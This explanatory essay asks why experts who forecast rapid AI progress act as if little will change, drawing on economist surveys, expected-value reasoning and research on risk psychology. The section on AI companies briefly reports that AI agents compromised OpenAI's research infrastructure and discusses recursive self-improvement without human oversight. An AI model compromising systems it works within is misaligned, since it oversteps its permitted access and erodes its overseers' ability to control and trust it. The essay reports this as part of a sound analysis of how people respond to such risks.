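# Why experts underreact to forecasts of rapid AI progress they themselves endorse

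## What it means to underreact to one's own forecast

Some people who forecast fast progress in artificial intelligence still save, plan, regulate and even forecast much as they would if they expected little to change. Economists are a well-measured case. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 of them in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet their median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, compared with a recent five-year average of 2.4%.

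People disagree about whether anything is wrong with that pair of answers, and two terms help keep the dispute clear. A *belief-behaviour gap* is an observed difference between what people forecast and what they do, which may or may not be a mistake. *Underreaction* means acting less than one's own stated probabilities, values and available options would justify, so to say that someone underreacts is to criticise them. Because the standard is the person's own, an economist who expects AI to stall cannot underreact to a forecast that only an engineer at an AI company believes.

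### Timelines, scenarios and conditional forecasts

An *AI timeline* is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In conversation people tend to reduce it to a single year, which leaves out most of the information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI soon, has published his distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". According to Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines*, the distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. He therefore also gives about a one in ten chance of a wait of 25 years or more, so a critic who asks whether he acts on his forecast has to specify which part of the distribution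 they mean.

*Rapid AI progress* means that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and many physical tasks by about 2030. In the rapid scenario that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, automated researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots can do the dishes in any home in the world. In their moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and helps laboratories improve existing technologies without revolutionising them. Only 14.0 points of the economists' 61.4% belong to the rapid scenario. Both scenarios describe what AI systems can do reliably and for no more than a professional's salary, but they don't specify how widely people use them.

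Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined *transformative AI* by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added more concrete tests. For example, AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which he wrote, later found that most newcomers misunderstood the definition, partly because it sounds so much like the common talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Two people can therefore agree that transformative AI is likely by 2035 but imagine very different worlds, and perhaps only one of them has a reason to rearrange a career around the forecast.

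A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of one thing assuming that another happens. The economists' median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 3.3% a year, assuming rapid progress. An unconditional forecast, such as their 2.5%, should be an average over all the scenarios, weighted by probability. If the rapid scenario has a probability of 14% and growth would otherwise be 2.4%, that scenario raises the average by only 0.14 × 0.9, or about an eighth of a percentage point. So a forecast near trend can come from someone who thinks rapid progress is improbable, or from someone who thinks it is probable but doubts that it would raise growth much within a few years.

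### What a charge of underreaction needs

To show that someone underreacts to their own forecast, a critic needs to know how likely the person thinks the outcome is, what consequences they expect, what they could do that would help, and what the downsides of doing it would be.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance of an event that would cost her $100. She can buy a measure for $10 that would halve the loss. It is worth $15 to her (30% of $50), so she should buy it. If she accepts all these numbers and still doesn't buy it, she is underreacting. But if the measure would cut the loss by only a fifth, it would be worth $6 (30% of $20), and she would be right not to buy it. Someone who knows only her forecast and that she did nothing can't tell whether she is underreacting.

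More generally, a measure pays when

p × L × r > c,

where p is the probability of the event, L the loss, r the share of the loss that the measure prevents, and c its cost. With her 30% and her loss of 100, the measure has to prevent at least a third of the loss to be worth 10. Her probability matters too, of course. At 60% even the weak measure would be worth 12 and she should buy it, while at 15% the strong one would be worth only 7.5. But a good deal of the argument about AI concerns r and c, and people can disagree about those while giving identical timelines.

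The calculation treats a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10, but someone who would be ruined by the larger loss may sensibly pay more than 6 for the weak measure, as people do when they insure a house. It also assumes that she must decide today. If she could wait a year, learn more and still buy the same protection at the same price, waiting would not be a mistake. Finally, it takes as given whether the consequences will be good or bad. Two people with the same timeline may have reason to do opposite things with their money if one expects AI to make everyone rich and the other expects it to take her job.

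Karnofsky, for example, acted in line with his forecast even though the probability was fairly modest. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and he said this view was an important reason Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a high priority. A 10% chance was enough because the other three items were also in place: the stakes he had in mind were on the scale of the industrial revolution, he had grants to make, and the money was there to be spent on one cause or another.

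The economists' answers don't show that they underreact, because a growth forecast is a second belief, not an action. A critic can fairly ask whether the two beliefs are consistent. But to say anything about the economists' behaviour, the critic would have to know what they do with their pensions, their research and their advice to governments, and what else they could usefully have done.

### AI progress in late 2026

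The forecasts concern a process already under way. Since Karger and colleagues closed their survey in February 2026, AI systems have taken over a growing share of AI research work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

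AI agents' abilities are uneven. According to OpenAI figures from November, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credits AI assistance with some 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's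 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check all the reasoning. Even so, the central figure was higher than some close observers had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

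The "RSI" in that title stands for *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the early part of this process as already happening, with AI systems doing some of the work of building their next versions.

Ordinary life has changed much less. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a person in conversation, and that many at the company found it strange that daily life "just kept going". Someone who watched that happen could conclude that people are slow to notice, or that AI milestones matter less than they sound.

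### Experts, companies and governments

Individual experts, AI companies and governments all stand accused of underreacting, but the accusation means something different for each.

An individual expert with a forecast on record has few ways to act on it. She can change her savings, her research topic, her job or the advice she gives, but she cannot slow AI down. The right response to even a firm belief in rapid progress may therefore be small and mostly private, so colleagues who see her carry on as usual learn little about what she thinks.

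AI companies can affect the thing they warn about, and for them the gap is between their public statements and what they build. In the same post that describes its progress towards an automated researcher, OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend). He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that each laboratory commit to limits on its models' capabilities, and cross a limit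 only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had caught up.

The companies do sometimes act on such worries. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. This shift may not matter for OpenAI's purpose, which was to secure one model. But the same restriction would have had a very low r if the purpose had been to slow AI research in general.

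A government seldom has a timeline of its own. Its ministers hear several from advisers who disagree, and the measures open to them are larger than anyone else's and need more consent. Forethought warns that ministers who learn how uncertain the experts are will feel free to believe whichever date suits them. It compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find that outcome credible. The comparison shows why picking a convenient date is a mistake, but it is weaker evidence that ministers underreact. A mayor knows roughly what an eruption does to a town and what an evacuation plan costs, whereas people don't agree on the effects of AI or the cost of preparing for it.

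### Rival explanations and disputed points

There are five common explanations for the gap, and only some of them imply that calm behaviour is a mistake. People may have read the forecast without ever experiencing anything like it, and they can choose differently when told the probabilities than when they sample the outcomes themselves (the *description-experience gap*). They may believe the forecast without feeling it, because people often judge a risk by how it feels (the *affect heuristic*) and, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes, a danger "seems more real" to the gut once one encounters it directly. Highly capable AI may change the economy slowly, as most of the economists in the 2026 survey expect. Uncertainty about timing may justify hedging, since a sensible plan has to allow for AI arriving late as well as soon. Finally, competition between companies and between states, and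 the way institutions work, may keep people who fully believe the forecast from acting on it on their own.

Which of these explanations is right depends largely on four disputed questions. The first is whether experts really believe the forecasts of rapid progress they give. The second is what savings and bond prices, which should partly reflect people's expectations, show about those beliefs. The third is whether people change their minds after using AI themselves or seeing *staged demonstrations*, which show an AI ability or failure in a setting built for the purpose. The fourth is whether people act differently after taking part in *scenario exercises*, structured role-plays in which participants make decisions in an imagined crisis.

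## The forecast has been read but never experienced

Nobody has lived in an economy where machines do most cognitive work better than people. An economist who gives that world a 14% chance by 2030, the average in the survey by Karger and colleagues, knows it only from descriptions and numbers, including her own forecast. She has lived through several decades in which computers improved enormously while mortgages, elections and teaching timetables went on much as before. If people rely more on what they have lived through than on what they have read, she will base her plans on those decades, even though she reported her forecast honestly.

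Psychologists have studied this difference for more than twenty years. Hertwig (2018) defines a description as a full or partial summary of a situation in symbols, such as words or percentages, and experience as an understanding gained by dealing with the situation oneself. People who learn the same odds in these two ways often make opposite choices. But the best-known result would suggest that experts overreact to AI forecasts, because people who have only read about an unlikely disaster tend to take it too seriously. To explain underreaction, we have to look at what happens when a description competes with long experience of ordinary life, and there is less evidence on that.

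### Two buttons and one paid choice

In the standard experiment, a participant sees two unmarked buttons on a computer screen. Each button stands for a gamble with fixed odds, which she does not know. Each click shows her a sum of money, which may differ from one click to the next. These practice draws are free and pay nothing, and she can sample either button as often as she likes. When she feels she knows enough, she picks one button for a final draw, which counts for real money. A second group reads the possible sums and their probabilities instead of sampling, then makes the same paid choice.

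Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004) ran a version with two decks of cards, which Weber describes in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. One deck held 50 cards worth $9 each. The other held 45 cards worth $10 and five worth nothing, so both decks paid $9 on average. Of the students who turned over cards until they were satisfied, 24% took the sure $9, compared with 72% of those who saw the odds on pie charts.

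The pattern reversed when the rare card was a prize. Offered $1 for sure or a 10% chance of $10, 68% of the students who had sampled took the dollar, compared with 40% of those who had read the odds. In both cases, the readers' choices gave more weight to the one-in-ten card than the samplers' choices did. But rarity can't fully explain the difference, because when the gamble was an even chance of $2 or nothing, 58% of the samplers and only 24% of the readers preferred a sure $1.

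*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When one option was safe and the other risky, choices made after sampling the outcomes differed from choices made after reading a description of them by an average of 20.2 percentage points. When both options were risky, the difference was about 7.5 points, and it nearly disappeared when the choices were scored another way. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports slightly lower figures from the same meta-analysis, 18.7 and 7 points.

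The expected gap therefore depends on the kind of choice an AI forecast informs. The gap is wide when people choose between a sure cost and a gamble, as when they decide whether to pay a fixed sum for protection. But someone deciding whether to change her research topic, or to move her savings from one kind of share to another, is comparing two gambles, and the experiments give much less reason to expect a gap there.

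Free sampling also differs from ordinary life in that its draws have no consequences. In another version of the experiment, every click wins or loses money, and participants have to learn as they go. The gaps are similar, at 22.7 points when a risky option is paired with a safe one and 7.9 when both options are risky.

### Why sampling changes the choice

The simplest cause is that people stop sampling early. In choices between a safe and a risky option, the median participant drew 14 times, or about seven times from each button. A 10% outcome has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of not appearing in seven draws, so nearly half of such participants would choose without ever seeing it. For a 1% outcome, the figure would be 93%. Across all the studies in which people decided when to stop, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases.

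The other 52% see the 10% outcome at least once in seven draws, which is more often than its true rate. So small samples leave some people with no experience of a danger and others with more than its true rate would predict.

Missing the rare outcome can explain only part of the card study's result. The students drew about 20 cards, or roughly ten from each deck. In ten draws from the risky deck, 35% of students would see no blank, 39% exactly one, and 26% two or more. One blank in ten gives an average of $9, the same as the safe deck. If everyone chose the deck with the better average, and those who saw a tie split evenly, about 54% would choose the risky deck, but 76% did.

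Wulff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with far more data. They selected the cases in which participants happened to see an outcome at close to its true rate, within a tenth either way. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough cases.

A second possible cause is *recency*, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight. A common model of learning represents it with a rule for updating how much an option seems to be worth:

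new value = old value + a × (latest outcome − old value)

The bracket is the surprise, and a is a fraction that sets how far one surprise moves the estimate. Suppose a student has turned over a run of $10 cards, values the risky deck at $10, and has a equal to 0.3. Her next three cards are a blank and two more tens:

1. After the blank, the value is 10 + 0.3 × (0 − 10) = $7.00.
2. After the first ten, it is 7 + 0.3 × (10 − 7) = $7.90.
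3. After the second ten, it is 7.90 + 0.3 × (10 − 7.90) = $8.53.

Two more tens raise it to $8.97 and then $9.28, so she again prefers the risky deck to a sure $9. The blank put her off for only four cards. Four cards in a row contain no blank 66% of the time, so she will usually prefer the risky deck, although the two decks are worth the same. Immediately after a blank, she badly undervalues it. Weber expects people who live with a hazard to react the same way, with too little concern most of the time and too much just after it strikes.

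Wulff and colleagues found a recency effect, in which later draws predicted choices better than earlier ones, only when participants decided when to stop drawing. The effect vanished when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. One possible reason is that people stop as soon as they see something that settles the matter, in which case the effect has little to do with fading memories. Nobody decides when to stop sampling ordinary life, so it isn't clear that recency would shape what people learn from it. This weakens recency as an explanation for how experts react to AI forecasts.

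Studies conflict on whether people give a rare outcome too little weight even when they know how often it came up. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found that people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight and 14 found that they give them too much. The difference between choices based on experience and choices based on a description is well established, but its causes are only partly understood.

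Two findings bear more closely on why people state a forecast and don't act on it. Limited evidence indicates that people who learn the odds by sampling outcomes can report fairly accurately how often each outcome appeared, at least when researchers pool their answers. But they choose differently from people who read the same odds. This suggests that someone can know a probability and still not act on it the way someone who had read it would.

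Reading about possible outcomes doesn't necessarily lead to better choices than experiencing them. When participants had seen every possible outcome, 66% of their choices went to the option with the higher average in their own sample. Readers picked the option with the higher expected value only 55% of the time. Even if experience explains why experts are calm about AI, their calm could still be the better response.

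### Description alone predicts alarm

Hertwig and Wulff give the example of a choice between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average, 3.2. In the original experiment, 64% of the people who read the odds chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled the outcomes instead.

An economist who gives rapid AI progress a 14% chance, and has only ever read about it, is in the same position as the readers. Someone who treats a described 14% as if it were larger will pay for measures that aren't worth their cost. If this overweighting were the only influence on economists, they would be preparing for AI more than their own forecasts justify.

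The same division appears outside the laboratory, in vaccination. According to Hertwig and Wulff, between 2 and 16 in every 10,000 children who receive the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine have a seizure caused by fever. A first-time parent who knows the risk only from this description may worry and hesitate. A doctor is less likely to worry, because at the lower rate it would take 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing a single case.

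Forecasters have only read about the event the AI forecast describes, but they have lived through years in which it did not happen. This difference can explain their calm only if they give the experience more weight than the description.

### When a warning meets years of quiet

Hertwig and Wulff distinguish people who have only a description of a risk, only experience of it, both, or neither. When people have both, experience often influences them more. In one analysis of 14 well-known quirks in how people choose between described gambles, most disappeared or reversed after a few choices with feedback, even though people could still see the full odds. Warnings also work better on people who receive them before they start than on people who have already taken the risk safely. Experience outweighs complicated descriptions more than simple ones, which puts a forecast given as a probability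 distribution over several decades at a disadvantage.

Hertwig and Wulff's most striking case is Vesuvius, where nearly 800,000 people live in the red zone despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of cash to move. The last eruption was in March 1944, so most of these residents have never seen one. To show what residents might infer from a long quiet spell, Hertwig and Wulff use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that a run will continue based on its length so far. After n quiet days, the chance that the next day is also quiet is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For someone who has lived there for 20 years, that is more than 99.9%.

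The same rule gives much less reassurance over longer periods. The chance that the next m days are all quiet is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 20 quiet years, or about 7,300 days, the chance of another quiet year is 95%, and the chance of another 20 quiet years is 50%. The rule is far too crude to forecast eruptions, but it shows how a resident who is right to feel safe every morning could still be wrong to take out a 30-year mortgage because of that feeling. People who plan a pension around AI could make the same mistake, since "tomorrow will be much like today" has been a good forecast on nearly every day of their lives.

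Hertwig and Wulff compare how South Koreans reacted to two threats. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, as well as six nuclear tests. When it fired a missile one morning in May 2017, a visiting American columnist heard no sirens and found the breakfast buffet at his Seoul hotel crowded. Yet South Koreans responded to COVID-19 quickly and forcefully, while most other countries had yet to act. In 2015 they had been through an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, when government secrecy and poor infection control set off a panic. On this account, South Koreans ignored the missiles after decades of harmless tests but feared the new virus because of their recent epidemic.

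The contrast fits, but it comes from a single country chosen because it fits, and it has another explanation. A hotel guest can do almost nothing about a missile, whereas testing, masks and isolation do a lot against a virus, so a country with no memory of either threat might have behaved the same way. South Korea's government also learned lessons about testing and control in 2015, so the experience may have worked through institutions as much as through individuals' feelings.

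If the account is right, frequent announcements about AI could make people calmer. An onlooker hears about a milestone such as the Turing test and then has an ordinary week, as she would after a warning about a missile that lands in the sea.

But missile tests are a poor model of AI in one respect. In the button experiments the odds stay fixed, so each draw is informative about the next. AI systems improve from year to year, so an uneventful year with one system is weak evidence about a year with a stronger one. Smoking is a closer comparison. Hertwig and Wulff point out that almost all young smokers have the same reassuring experience, because the risk of dying from lung cancer builds up over decades. That experience accurately reflects the risk in their early years but misleads them about the risk later on.

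Experience can also make people more cautious, as MERS apparently did, although the caution may not last. A study of young drivers found that they drove less riskily for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month their risky driving rose again, though not to its earlier level. Another study, of 1,300 settlements that had suffered major floods, found that people moved back towards the river in the second generation. A serious AI accident might also make people more cautious for a limited time.

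### Waiting or acting on climate change

No experiment of this kind has tested how experts act on their own AI timelines. The closest is about climate change, which is also uncertain, delayed and mostly known from other people's forecasts. Dutt and Gonzalez (2010), in *Why Do We Want to Delay Actions on Climate Change?*, gave 101 Carnegie Mellon students a choice about a carbon tax. They could pay $1,400 now, or wait and risk a much larger bill. That bill was $18,000 in ten years in some problems and $340,000 in a hundred years in others, and its probability was either 5% or 95%. About half the students read these figures. The others pressed two unmarked buttons to find out, and each simulated year of delay took one second.

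The students chose to wait 47% of the time after sampling and 33% after reading. Almost all of the difference came from the problems with a 5% risk. The samplers drew fewer than five times on average, so most never saw the large bill. In the 5% problems, those who didn't see it waited in 70 of 88 choices, while those who did waited in only 4 of 12, a lower share than among the readers. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that a small sample leaves most people too relaxed and a few alarmed.

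Waiting could be a reasonable gamble when the possible bill was small. On the stated figures, a 5% chance of $18,000 costs $900 on average, less than the $1,400 for acting now. A 5% chance of $340,000 costs $17,000 on average, about twelve times as much as acting now. The students who sampled missed this difference, and 74% of them waited in each case. Among readers, 55% waited when the bill was smaller and 44% when it was larger.

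In *Climate Risk Communication*, Dutt and Gonzalez report a later, similar experiment with 87 students. This time the risk was 20% or 80%, and students who waited earned interest on their money. The difference between reading and sampling was much smaller. It was statistically significant in only two of the eight problems, and in opposite directions.

| Chance of the larger bill | Waited after sampling | Waited after reading | Experiment |
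|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 50% | Dutt and Gonzalez (2010) |
| 20% | 71% | 68% | Dutt and Gonzalez, follow-up |
| 80% | 34% | 40% | Dutt and Gonzalez, follow-up |
| 95% | 20% | 14% | Dutt and Gonzalez (2010) |

The two experiments differ in too many ways for the table to show a smooth trend, but the only wide gap is at 5%. The follow-up also found that readers waited more often when the bill was smaller or further off, while students who had sampled showed no significant response to its size or timing.

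Neither experiment tests the repaired argument about AI. Each student had either a description or a sample, whereas an expert has both a description and a lifetime of ordinary days. The tasks were also very simple, and waiting ten seconds to see a number is little like working for a decade. Most experiments in this field are similarly simple, asking people to choose repeatedly between two options after seeing samples of numbers (Olschewski, 2023, *The Future of Decisions From Experience*).

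Dutt and Gonzalez call experience a "double-edged sword" because it can also reduce waiting. In another of their experiments, students tried to control carbon dioxide in a simulated atmosphere and saw at once how hard it was. Afterwards, they chose to wait less often than students who hadn't used the simulation. But simulated experience doesn't always make people more cautious. Hertwig and Wulff describe an investment study in which students who sampled possible returns put more money into a risky fund than students who read about it. The students who sampled also estimated the chance of a loss more accurately, so sampling may have reduced an excessive fear of losing money.

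### Experts for whom rapid progress is neither rare nor remote

Researchers on the description-experience gap often treat an outcome as rare if its probability is 20% or less, a cut-off that Wulff and colleagues admit is arbitrary. The economists' 14% for rapid progress is below that cut-off, but their 61.4% for moderate or rapid progress is above it, as is a forecast like Kokotajlo's. Theories about how people treat rare events don't obviously apply to someone who thinks the event is more likely than not.

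For such a person, a description alone might even produce complacency. In another problem from the early experiments, participants chose between losing 3 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4. Of those who read the odds, 72% gambled, against 44% of those who learned them by sampling, as if the readers gave too much weight to the 20% chance of losing nothing. That would support the simple version of the explanation, but the gamble lost 3.2 on average, only 0.2 more than the certain loss. In the first climate experiment, where a 95% risk made the expected loss from waiting far larger than the cost of acting, only 14% of readers waited. People who believe that AI will probably transform their lives, and that preparing would be easy and effective, are in a situation closer to the climate experiment.

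AI experts do have experience of AI. OpenAI's research staff, for example, already rely heavily on AI agents. But AI experts have not experienced the consequences that the forecasts describe, such as much faster growth or the loss of most office jobs. Economists, by contrast, have studied the economy for their whole careers and may know AI mainly as a tool for writing and coding.

Using AI could lower people's expectations of it as well as raise them. A user who gets a bad answer early on may stop asking and so never find out that later models have improved. Hertwig and Wulff call this the *hot-stove effect*, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids even cold stoves. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2024 is still judging them by a few answers from very old models.

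If this explanation is right, people who have watched AI take over parts of their own work should act on the forecast more than people who have only read about it, even when both groups have the same timeline and the same view of the consequences. Comparing AI researchers with economists would not settle this, since many people join AI companies because they already take rapid progress seriously. Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI first-hand avoid that problem.

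## The forecast is believed but not felt

Some experts who expect AI to advance quickly say they don't feel as if this is coming. Another explanation for the gap between experts' beliefs and their behaviour is that they lack this feeling. People take precautions when they are worried, and they can accept a forecast without becoming worried.

Flood insurance is hard to sell even with heavy subsidies, but people who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy it. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reports that personal experience still made a difference after researchers allowed for how likely people thought a flood was. Two homeowners can therefore give the same forecast, and only the one who knows a flood victim buys insurance. But someone who has seen a flood may also have learned how much damage it does, which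 would give them a better reason to insure as well as a stronger feeling.

### Risk as feelings

Most theories of choice assume that people decide by estimating how likely and how bad the possible outcomes are, and that any fear they feel is a by-product. Loewenstein and colleagues proposed the *risk-as-feelings* hypothesis, in which fear and worry at the moment of decision influence behaviour directly and often override the person's own judgement. The two can conflict because feelings depend on things that hardly enter a careful estimate, such as how soon the danger is and how vividly the person can picture it.

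Damasio and colleagues studied people who seemed to understand a risk without fearing it. Players drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but the $100 decks also had occasional losses large enough that players who kept drawing from them lost money overall. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, understood the game and wanted to win. After a large loss they avoided the bad decks for a few turns, as healthy players did, but they went back sooner and often went bankrupt. Healthy players' skin showed signs of arousal just before they drew from a risky deck, while the patients' skin did not.

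Loewenstein and colleagues point out that this result depends on how the experimenters designed the decks. If the risky decks had paid better on average, the patients would have beaten the healthy players, whose fear would have kept them away from those decks. Fear makes people more cautious whether or not caution helps them. Many employees, for example, have earned less on their retirement savings because fear led them to keep the money in safe bonds.

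Feelings also respond oddly to probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, compared outcomes that stir strong feelings with outcomes that don't. In one of their studies, people named the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful electric shock:

| Chance of the outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
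| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

The participants offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a nearly certain shock, and who scaled that sum by probability, would offer about 10 cents. Physical measurements in other experiments fit this pattern. When people waited for a possible shock, their arousal depended on its strength but not its likelihood, unless they knew the chance was zero.

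If feelings about AI work the same way, they will depend much more on how well people can picture an outcome than on how likely they think it is. An economist who raised her probability of rapid progress from 14% to 60% might feel no different, while someone who vividly pictures disaster might be as frightened at 1% as at 60%. We could then infer rather little about what people do from their timelines.

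### The affect heuristic

*Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) contrasts two ways of dealing with danger, instinctive feeling and deliberate analysis, and calls reliance on feeling the *affect heuristic*. Someone using this shortcut judges a technology's risk by how much she likes it, which is much easier than adding up the ways it could hurt people.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his co-authors noticed that people who judge a technology's risks and benefits by the same feeling would link two judgements that ought to be separate. They would think that whatever they like is safe and useful and whatever they dislike is dangerous and useless. In reality, high risks and high benefits should tend to go together, because societies usually tolerate very risky activities only when the benefits are large.

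In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson (2000) tested the idea on 54 Australian students. The students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, pesticides and swimming pools. About half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. Students who rated an item as riskier tended to rate it as less beneficial, and this tendency was stronger under time pressure. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.12 for students who could take their time and −0.37 for those in a hurry.

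In a second experiment, 213 American students read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. One text described the good safety record of nuclear power and left out its benefits. On a ten-point scale, the average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, as intended, but the average rating of its benefit also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02. Across all the texts, only half the attempts to change a rating succeeded, and when they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time.

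Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people and found the same link, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. They also point out that the experiment doesn't show that feelings cause the link. A participant might reason, for example, that an industry with a good safety record is probably well run and therefore useful.

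Even if feelings do cause it, the affect heuristic explains something slightly different from the belief-behaviour gap, because the heuristic changes what people believe. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may conclude that advanced AI will do little harm, and then do nothing about it. Her forecast may be wrong, but her inaction is consistent with it. Only the risk-as-feelings hypothesis covers the person who says that the harm is likely and large, and still does nothing.

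### Why distant events stir less feeling

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, may explain why someone who believes a forecast feels so little about it. People picture distant events abstractly and near ones in detail. In Weber's example, someone invited to speak at a conference has only a general idea of the event two years ahead, but in the last few days she thinks about a particular trip on Monday. People respond emotionally to details, so they feel much less about an event they picture abstractly.

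This creates an imbalance because a precaution usually takes money or a weekend now, while the harm it would prevent is years away and hard to picture. Economists describe similar behaviour as discounting a delay steeply when it starts today and much less when it starts years from now. Weber thinks this description mostly restates the behaviour, whereas construal level theory at least proposes a cause.

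If a conference two years away feels distant, so does advanced AI in 2030. The theory also predicts that people will worry more as the date approaches, even if they don't think the event has become more likely. Researchers can test this by giving people different dates for advanced AI.

### Weber on worry about global warming

In 2006, Weber used these ideas to explain why the public was so much calmer about global warming than climate scientists. She argued that worry prompts people to protect themselves, but that statistics rarely make them worry. When feeling and analysis disagree, people usually follow the feeling. Someone with a phobia therefore takes more precautions than her own analysis recommends, and someone who has read the climate statistics may take fewer. Women worry more than men about financial risks on average, and they also join voluntary pension plans more often and pay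 more into them, although worry may not be the only reason.

Studies of dozens of hazards had found that two qualities make people feel at risk: dread, which is strongest for catastrophic dangers beyond their control, and unfamiliarity. In 2006, Weber conjectured that gradual warming would score low on both, because everyone knows what hot weather is like and a resident of Miami can imagine moving to Vancouver. Weber (2020), in *Seeing Is Believing*, reports that one of her doctoral students later tested this and found that climate change scored far below the average hazard on dread, while extreme weather and natural disasters scored high.

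Weber warned that trying to fix this by frightening people would have two side effects. The first is that they may worry less about other things, because people seem to have a limited capacity for worry, which she calls a *finite pool of worry*. In one experiment, Argentine farmers planned a growing season and rated how much they worried about politics, the weather and prices, then did the same again after seeing a forecast of bad weather. The second time, they worried more about the weather but less about politics, although nothing political had changed. An expert who is already anxious about a war or her mortgage may likewise have little worry left for AI, and a campaign that frightened ministers about AI might make them less careful about something else.

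Weber calls the other side effect the *single-action bias*. Worried people tend to take one protective step and then stop, even if it wasn't the best one. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often stop looking and miss others. In the early 1990s, American farmers concerned about global warming changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops, or lobbied the government, but they hardly ever did more than one of these. According to Weber, the first step relieves the worry and so removes the motive for a second.

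Stopping after one step can also be sensible. The woman with a 30% chance of losing $100 was right to pay $10 to halve the loss, but that left only $50 at stake. Halving the loss again would save her $7.50 on average, so she would be right not to pay another $10 for it. Similarly, Weber cites a later study in which farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, but a farmer with full silos may need insurance less. An AI researcher who signs an open letter and then carries on as before may have relieved her conscience, or she may have considered the other options and found nothing else worth doing.

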